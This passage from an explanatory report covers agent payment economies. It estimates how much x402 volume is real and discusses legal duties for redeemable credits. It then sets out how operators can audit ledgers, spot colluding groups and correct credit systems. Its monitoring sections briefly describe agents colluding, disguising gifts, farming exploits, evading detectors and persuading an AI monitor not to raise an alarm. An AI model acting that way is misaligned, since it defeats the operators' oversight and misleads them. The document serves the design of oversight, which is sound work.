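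None of the four standards issues its own credits. USDC, a stablecoin, made up 99.6% of the money that Hodge traced through x402. Agents that use x402 therefore earn something very close to dollars from the start, and there is no exchange step at which a person could delay a suspicious withdrawal. Hodge notes that nobody reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's transfer. For now, these systems are close to the permeable economy that Tomašev and colleagues expected to emerge by default.

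### How much of the volume is real

The analysis company Chainalysis counted 138.5 million x402 transactions up to the end of September 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). A summary of a June discussion by the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) mentions a reported total of more than 150 million.

Even counting x402 payments is difficult. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that they leave the same blockchain record as any other authorised USDC transfer of the same type, so counting those transfers gives only an upper limit. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted only transfers by known x402 facilitators. This reduced the count on Base only slightly, from 140.3 million to 136.7 million, but cut the total value from $772 million to $44 million.

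Ling and colleagues then traced where the money went between September 2025 and June 2026. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
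| To a linked wallet | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. In another group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet, which sent 98% of what it received back to the wallet that had funded the 337.

This is similar to wash trading, and x402 makes it unusually cheap because the facilitator pays the transaction fee. Recording all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. If a high payment count brings any reward, someone who pays no fees can profit from payments that achieve nothing.

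Payments between linked wallets aren't necessarily fake. A company that holds wallets for many customers' agents could produce the same pattern by moving money between them, much as an operator moves credits in its own ledger. Ling and colleagues therefore give a lower estimate of $187,861, which counts only payments to services advertised in the main x402 catalogue from payers with no detected link to them, and an upper estimate of $20.3 million, which counts every payment that was not provably fictitious. Even the lower estimate may be too high, since some links between payers and sellers may have gone undetected. The catalogue contained 25,163 offers on Base, but only 249 recipients had ever earned as much as $10.

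Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, used different tests on x402 payments across three blockchains. Removing self-payments, sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and bulk payments from one or two sources left $25.6 million of the original $52.7 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that appeared to come from AI agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Even the upper figure could be too low, because both tests excluded payers that always paid the same price, and an agent that does one job may buy the same service every time.

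In a study it funded, Visa puts x402's volume at $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing wash trades and tests. MPP handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Visa's totals work out to an average payment of about 14 cents on x402 and 22 cents on MPP, although Visa describes the average on both systems as a fraction of a cent.

These studies cover different periods and blockchains, so their totals aren't directly comparable. But Hodge and Ling et al. both found that about half of the value failed their tests. Hodge estimates that agents were moving only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. An OKX executive predicted a trillion-dollar market within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The payment systems work, but so far they offer little evidence about how a large economy of agents would behave.

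### Legal duties that redeemable credits can trigger

Letting people cash out can turn an operator into a regulated financial business. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued guidance in 2013 on virtual currencies that have an equivalent value in real money or can substitute for it. A business that issues such a currency and can redeem it counts as a money transmitter if it accepts and transmits the currency, or buys or sells it. It must then register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Many states also require a licence. Linden Lab moved its users' US dollar balances to a licensed subsidiary, Tilia, in 2019.

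The US GENIUS Act of 2025 adds rules for digital currencies that run on a distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, and that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount. Issuers need approval and must report their reserves every month. Credits in an operator's private database would normally fall outside the law, even if they were redeemable.

In the European Union, an issuer of credits can have legal duties before anyone exchanges them for money. The Electronic Money Directive of 2009 covers electronic value that an issuer sells for money, that gives the holder a claim on the issuer, and that others accept as payment. The issuer needs authorisation and must safeguard customers' money and redeem the electronic money at face value on request. The directive exempts electronic money that people can use only within a limited network or for a limited range of goods. It is unlikely to apply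 to an operator that gives credits only to its own agents, because that operator sells nothing to the public. An operator that sells credits to other companies, whose agents then pay each other with them, should get legal advice before it starts, even if it never plans to buy the credits back.

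## How an operator can monitor and correct a credit system

Fake work, secret partnerships and software faults do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. An operator with a complete ledger can start with arithmetic, which shows whether credits have appeared, vanished or moved without a record. Prices and trading patterns can reveal problems that arithmetic does not, but they are harder to interpret.

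### Checking that the ledger adds up

For every transfer, the operator should record the payer, the recipient, the amount, the time and the job. For new credits, it should also record which rule created them and which check the work passed. Each agent's balance should then equal its previous balance plus what it received minus what it paid.

In the bug-fix example, the coding agent should end with 135 credits and the testing agent with 110. A fault could move 20 credits from one to the other without recording a transfer.

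| | Opening balance | Net transfers in the ledger | Expected balance | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 100 | +35 | 135 | 155 |
| Testing agent | 100 | +10 | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | +45 | 245 | 245 |

The total is correct, so an operator that checked only the total would miss the fault.

Balances can also match their histories when the payouts are wrong. If a rule pays twice for the same fix and records both payments as rewards, the balance will still match the history. The operator therefore has to calculate separately how many credits it should have issued. If 160 fixes passed their checks and each was worth 60 credits, the day's rewards should total 9,600. If the ledger shows 10,200, it contains ten extra payments.

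*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* gives a detailed example of such checks. After its 91 simulation runs, a separate program written in a different programming language recalculated the results from the raw records. For each agent, the change in cash and bank balance had to equal the sum of its transactions. Every run passed this check, and 17 of the program's 19 checks had no failures.

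The other two checks failed for reasons that an operator could easily run into. A figure for inequality matched in just 28 runs, because the simulation sometimes calculated it after another run had changed the same town, though the differences were only about 0.001. Counts of language-model tokens matched in all 73 runs with Qwen but in none of the 18 with gpt-oss-20b, because one count included malformed responses and the other left them out. An operator that billed agents from the count without malformed responses would give away the computing time used to produce them.

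The researchers also compared the system's figure for total money with the sum of all agents' balances, and the two matched at all 41,328 hourly snapshots. But as the paper describes this check, both figures cover only money held by agents, not the money they had spent at businesses. If a fault had wiped out a café's cash, the figures would still have matched. An operator's check should cover every account that can hold credits, including escrow, paused agents' accounts and the operator's own.

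### Warning signs and normal variation

Once the ledger adds up, the operator can watch for unusual changes in how agents use their credits.

| Change | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More credits paid per verified result | Exploit farming | Harder jobs |
| Higher prices for computing time | Too many credits | Fewer hours on sale |
| Slower spending | Hoarding | Agents are saving for a large job |
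| A few agents hold a growing share | Control over something scarce | They do better work |
| A small group trades mostly with itself | Collusion | A team that works well together |

Alarms are useful only if the operator knows how much these figures vary when nothing is wrong. The Pokhara researchers tested this by running the simulation with a second arrangement of agents and places, which they expected to make no difference. Inequality and median wealth barely changed, but agents used their tools 9% more and failed economic actions fell by 15.5%. An alarm set to go off at a 10% change in failures would have been triggered even though nothing was wrong. The comparison used only six matched pairs of runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. An operator could run a few identical copies of its own system to measure how much the figures normally vary.

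Averages can hide problems too. In the same simulations, three conversation tools accounted for 80% of all failed actions, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could have at once. Agents hit this limit 3,894 times in one run. The other tools failed only 4% of the time, so a serious fault in payments could have gone unnoticed in the overall failure rate. Small tests can also miss faults, as an early test with three tools did with one that affected real runs. To test its alarms, an operator should replay real transactions with some known frauds added.

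### Finding hidden groups in transfer networks

Members of a ring can keep their balances looking ordinary, but they usually have to move credits among themselves. In the earlier example, a writer overpaid an analyst, which later sent 40 credits back for nothing. The operator can draw each agent as a point and each payment as a line, then look for groups that trade far more with each other than with anyone else. It can then calculate how much the members of such a group earn from outsiders.

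Most of the evidence on this method comes from searches for gold farmers in online games. A game administrator describes a simple case in The Escapist. Four suspected farmers gave their gold to the same low-level character within 24 hours, and that character's account shared a credit card with one of theirs.

In 2010, Brian Keegan and colleagues studied the trading networks of banned EverQuest II players. According to *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011), the farmers' connections differed from those of ordinary players and of the farmers' own intermediaries, and resembled those in real drug-trafficking networks. *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, by Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, reports that the farmers relied heavily on intermediaries the company hadn't caught.

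Ahmad and colleagues then looked for links that don't involve payment. Players in EverQuest II can let others enter their houses and remove things from them, which requires some trust. They conclude that farmers trusted well-connected players whom the company hadn't caught, but not each other. Their figures only partly support this. The average farmer had such links with 1.82 other players, of whom 0.29, or about one in six, were identified farmers. The company had banned only 151 of 12,667 accounts for gold farming, about one in 84, so farmers were linked to each other more often than chance would predict.

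The paper also counts anyone with a link to a farmer as an "affiliate", which could include innocent friends. The later *Illicit bits* (Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, 2011) reported much better predictions from analysing the items that farmers traded. *Guilt by association?* (Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues, 2013) compared passing suspicion along network links with looking for players who behave like known farmers. It found that relabelling players by their behaviour improved the results.

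*Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) gives clearer figures for AION, another fantasy game. Payments for which the payer received nothing made up 1.9% of transactions but 62% of the money that changed hands. Farmers passed what they collected to "bankers", who sold it for real money. A character counted as a farmer if more than 80% of its trades were one-sided and it met several other conditions. For bankers, the threshold was 95%. These rules found 555 characters, including a few "merchants" who sold the farmers' goods. Adding characters that used similar internet addresses and traded with these groups raised the number to 2,811.

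To test the method, Kwon and colleagues started with a few banned characters and searched for their associates. The search found 692 characters, of which 601 (87%) were on the company's ban list. The other 91 may have been innocent, or the company may not have caught them yet. Starting from known offenders is also easier than searching a whole population, and the test didn't measure how many farmers the method missed.

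*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) grouped traders in the game Lineage by the shape of their networks. The shapes included stars, in which many characters trade with a few central ones, and chains, in which each character passes its goods to the next. The paper then checked how many members of each group the game company had banned for using bots.

| Type of group | Share of all traders | Share of its members banned |
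|---|---|---|
| Large stars | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Main trading community | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Players with only one or two partners | 3.8% | 7.6% |

By these figures, large stars contained about 70% of the banned traders, but also about 20% of those the company hadn't banned. Farming was very common on this server, where the company had banned about a third of all traders. If only 100 of 10,000 AI agents were cheating, a test with the same error rates would flag about 70 cheats and more than 1,900 honest agents. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because some of the unbanned traders were probably farmers too. But an agent that sells a popular service also sits at the centre of a star, so an operator should treat the shape as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

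The low figure for chains doesn't settle whether the analysis was right to call them suspicious. Lineage charged characters a duty if they bought or sold through shops more than 40 times a week. Members of a chain avoided the duty by passing all their goods to another character when they reached the limit, then taking them back a week later. They made money by reselling goods, which doesn't require a bot, so they might not appear on a list of players banned for using bots even if the analysis was right.

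Farmers adapted to enforcement as well as to fees. During ten rounds of bans over 12 weeks in AION, they kept spare accounts, moved their money and sometimes paused until a round was over. On Lineage's older servers, a few large groups split into subgroups, which limited their losses if the company found one. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the farming accounts caught in EverQuest II may have been expendable ones that drew attention away from the rest.

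An operator of AI agents would need different clues, because its agents may all run in the same data centre, where shared internet addresses reveal little. An agent can also disguise a gift by buying a worthless report, so the operator should look for payments far above the usual price and purchases that the buyer never uses. If the operator deletes the agents it flags and copies the rest, it will select for agents that its detector misses. It should keep at least one detection method out of that process and use it only to estimate how much cheating remains.

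### Choosing a correction

| Correction | How soon it works | Honest agents it harms | What agents may do if they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower payout | At once for new credits, over weeks for the total | Those who do that kind of work | Rush to claim the old rate |
| Higher fee or charge | Over days or weeks | Heavy users or savers | Buy or spend early |
| Spending limit | At once | Those with large jobs | Spread spending over several accounts |
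| Frozen account | At once | An innocent owner and anyone waiting for payment | Keep little in any one account |
| Trading halt | At once | Everyone with work in progress | Trade faster before it starts |
| Reversed transaction | Hours to weeks, depending on the tracing | Sellers who have already delivered | Spend quickly on things the operator can't take back |

**Payouts and charges** are best for correcting the total supply. In the earlier example, agents together receive 10,000 new credits a day, pay a 4% daily charge and hold 250,000 credits. Halving the payout would eventually reduce the supply to 125,000, but getting halfway there would take 17 days. Doubling the charge to 8% would reach the same total, getting halfway in about 8 days. The higher charge works faster because it removes more of the credits agents already hold, which also makes it harder on agents that were saving for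 a good reason.

Spending limits should apply to all the accounts that one owner controls. Otherwise agents can move from one account to the next, as the Lineage traders did.

**Freezes** do the most damage when they target the accounts where a group stores its credits. Over three months, Kwon and colleagues identified 3,725 farmers in AION but only 76 bankers. Groups easily replaced banned farmers, so the company switched to banning bankers and confiscated much more money with far fewer bans. However, gold-farming networks stayed connected through both random and targeted removals in simulated attacks, according to The Escapist. The two findings are compatible because a group can lose its money and still have enough connections to start again.

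A frozen agent can't earn, so the operator should suspend its rent during an investigation. Otherwise an innocent agent could go bankrupt before anyone clears it.

**Halts** have to be automatic if agents trade quickly. If they make 1,000 payments a minute and a person takes ten minutes to answer an alarm, 10,000 payments go through before anyone responds. Tomašev and colleagues argue that protections need to be set up in advance because people often won't be able to oversee agents in real time. A rule could stop transfers when the price of computing time doubles within ten minutes, and people could then decide when to restart them. Letting agents keep using computing time they have already bought would limit the harm from a halt.

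A halt also gives staff time to trace what went wrong, as it did in Diablo III. No one seems to have tested halts with populations of language-model agents, so it isn't clear how much the agents would rush to trade if they expected one.

A mistaken payment is hard to reverse once the agent has spent the credits. Suppose an agent with 50 credits receives 100 by mistake, then pays a supplier 90 for real work. It has 60 left, so the operator can recover only 60 of the 100. Taking the other 40 from the supplier would give every agent a reason to investigate its customers before accepting payment, which would slow honest trade. Writing the 40 off would reward agents that spend mistaken payments quickly. Recording a debt of 40 against the first agent is probably fairest, but it works only if that agent stays in service and keeps earning.

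The operator should add a correcting entry to the ledger and leave the original in place. If it deleted the original, later balances would not match the agents' histories.

### Identities and accountable owners

Limits and freezes work only if the operator knows which accounts are controlled by the same person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which would verify the identity of a person or company and link it to an agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when necessary, such as for legal action. More than one person may be responsible for an agent, including the employee who uses it and the manager who reviews its work.

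Chan and colleagues also propose IDs for individual running copies of an agent, since copies of one model can have different users, tools and memories. An ID could carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the copy may use and how much autonomy it has. With these IDs, an operator could freeze one misbehaving copy without stopping the others.

They also propose "oversight layers" that let people intervene in an agent's actions, systems for reporting incidents, and "rollbacks" that undo what an agent has done. Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if only one organisation adopts them, while IDs are useful only if others recognise them. An operator that owns all its agents can therefore start using all of these internally. A marketplace with many owners must first get them to agree on a common system.

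Tomašev and colleagues focus on protecting the market as a whole. They suggest dividing it into partly separate markets to keep a failure in one from spreading, and using credentials that other agents can verify. They also warn that protections must account for agents' known weaknesses, such as making up facts and being easily manipulated. This is especially important if the operator uses an AI agent to monitor the others, because a suspect could try to persuade it not to raise an alarm.

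These are proposals, whereas researchers have tested ledger checks in simulations and game companies have used transfer networks to act against real offenders. Some parts have precedents, since banks verify their customers and many websites require users to log in. But Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents dealing with each other.

### What a complete ledger leaves out

A ledger shows who paid whom, but not why. In the online game Lineage, giving an item to a friend looks the same in the log as delivering one that the recipient bought for real money outside the game. Lee and colleagues compared their weekly estimates of these real-money sales with records from two websites that had about 90% of the traffic in this market. The correlation was 0.47, so the estimates followed the recorded sales only loosely.

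Agents can also exchange favours without paying. A reviewer might approve another agent's poor work today and expect the same treatment tomorrow. The operator could look for this in approval records, just as Ahmad and colleagues studied permissions to enter houses, but it can't record favours exchanged outside its system.

Nor does a payment show whether the work was good, so the operator still has to check samples of the work itself.

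### Who checks the operator

An operator can create credits whenever it likes, and if it records them as rewards, every balance will still match its history. Suppose agents hold 250,000 credits and the operator gives a favoured agent another 50,000. Every other agent's share of the total falls by a sixth. If the operator owns all the agents, it mainly harms itself by distorting prices and making it harder to tell which agents do good work. But it takes value from any customers who have bought credits.

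Dividing powers among several people, which EBank failed to do, makes it harder for one insider to abuse the system. The person who writes the payout rules shouldn't also be able to issue credits, and neither that person nor whoever issues credits should be able to edit the ledger. In AION, at least three staff members had to agree to ban a player, and players could appeal. An operator could let one person order a short halt when delay would be harmful, but require two people to issue extra credits or reverse a payment.

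Kwon and colleagues treated a banned player's failure to appeal as evidence of guilt. That is weak evidence even for people, who may quit the game instead of appealing, and a deleted AI agent can't appeal. Someone who didn't order the freeze should review each case before the operator deletes the agent.

Fixed rules also make it harder for an operator to play favourites. The Pokhara researchers decided in advance to reject any run whose tourist arrivals fell below a floor of 56.5. They rejected one run at 56 even though it passed every other check. If an operator publishes its limits on new credits beforehand, others can more easily notice when it breaks them.

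To expose secret edits, the operator can give each ledger entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes every code after it, so an outside auditor who saves the latest code each day can tell if someone has since altered an earlier entry. The codes don't show whether an entry was true when it was made, so the auditor also needs independent evidence, such as the data centre's own records of computing time.

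The Pokhara researchers published their analysis code and the records of all their accepted runs and seven they had set aside. Anyone can recalculate their results, but they haven't released the simulation itself, so outsiders can't check whether it recorded events correctly. An auditor who receives only an operator's exported ledger has the same problem, so auditors should also be able to inspect the software that writes the ledger.
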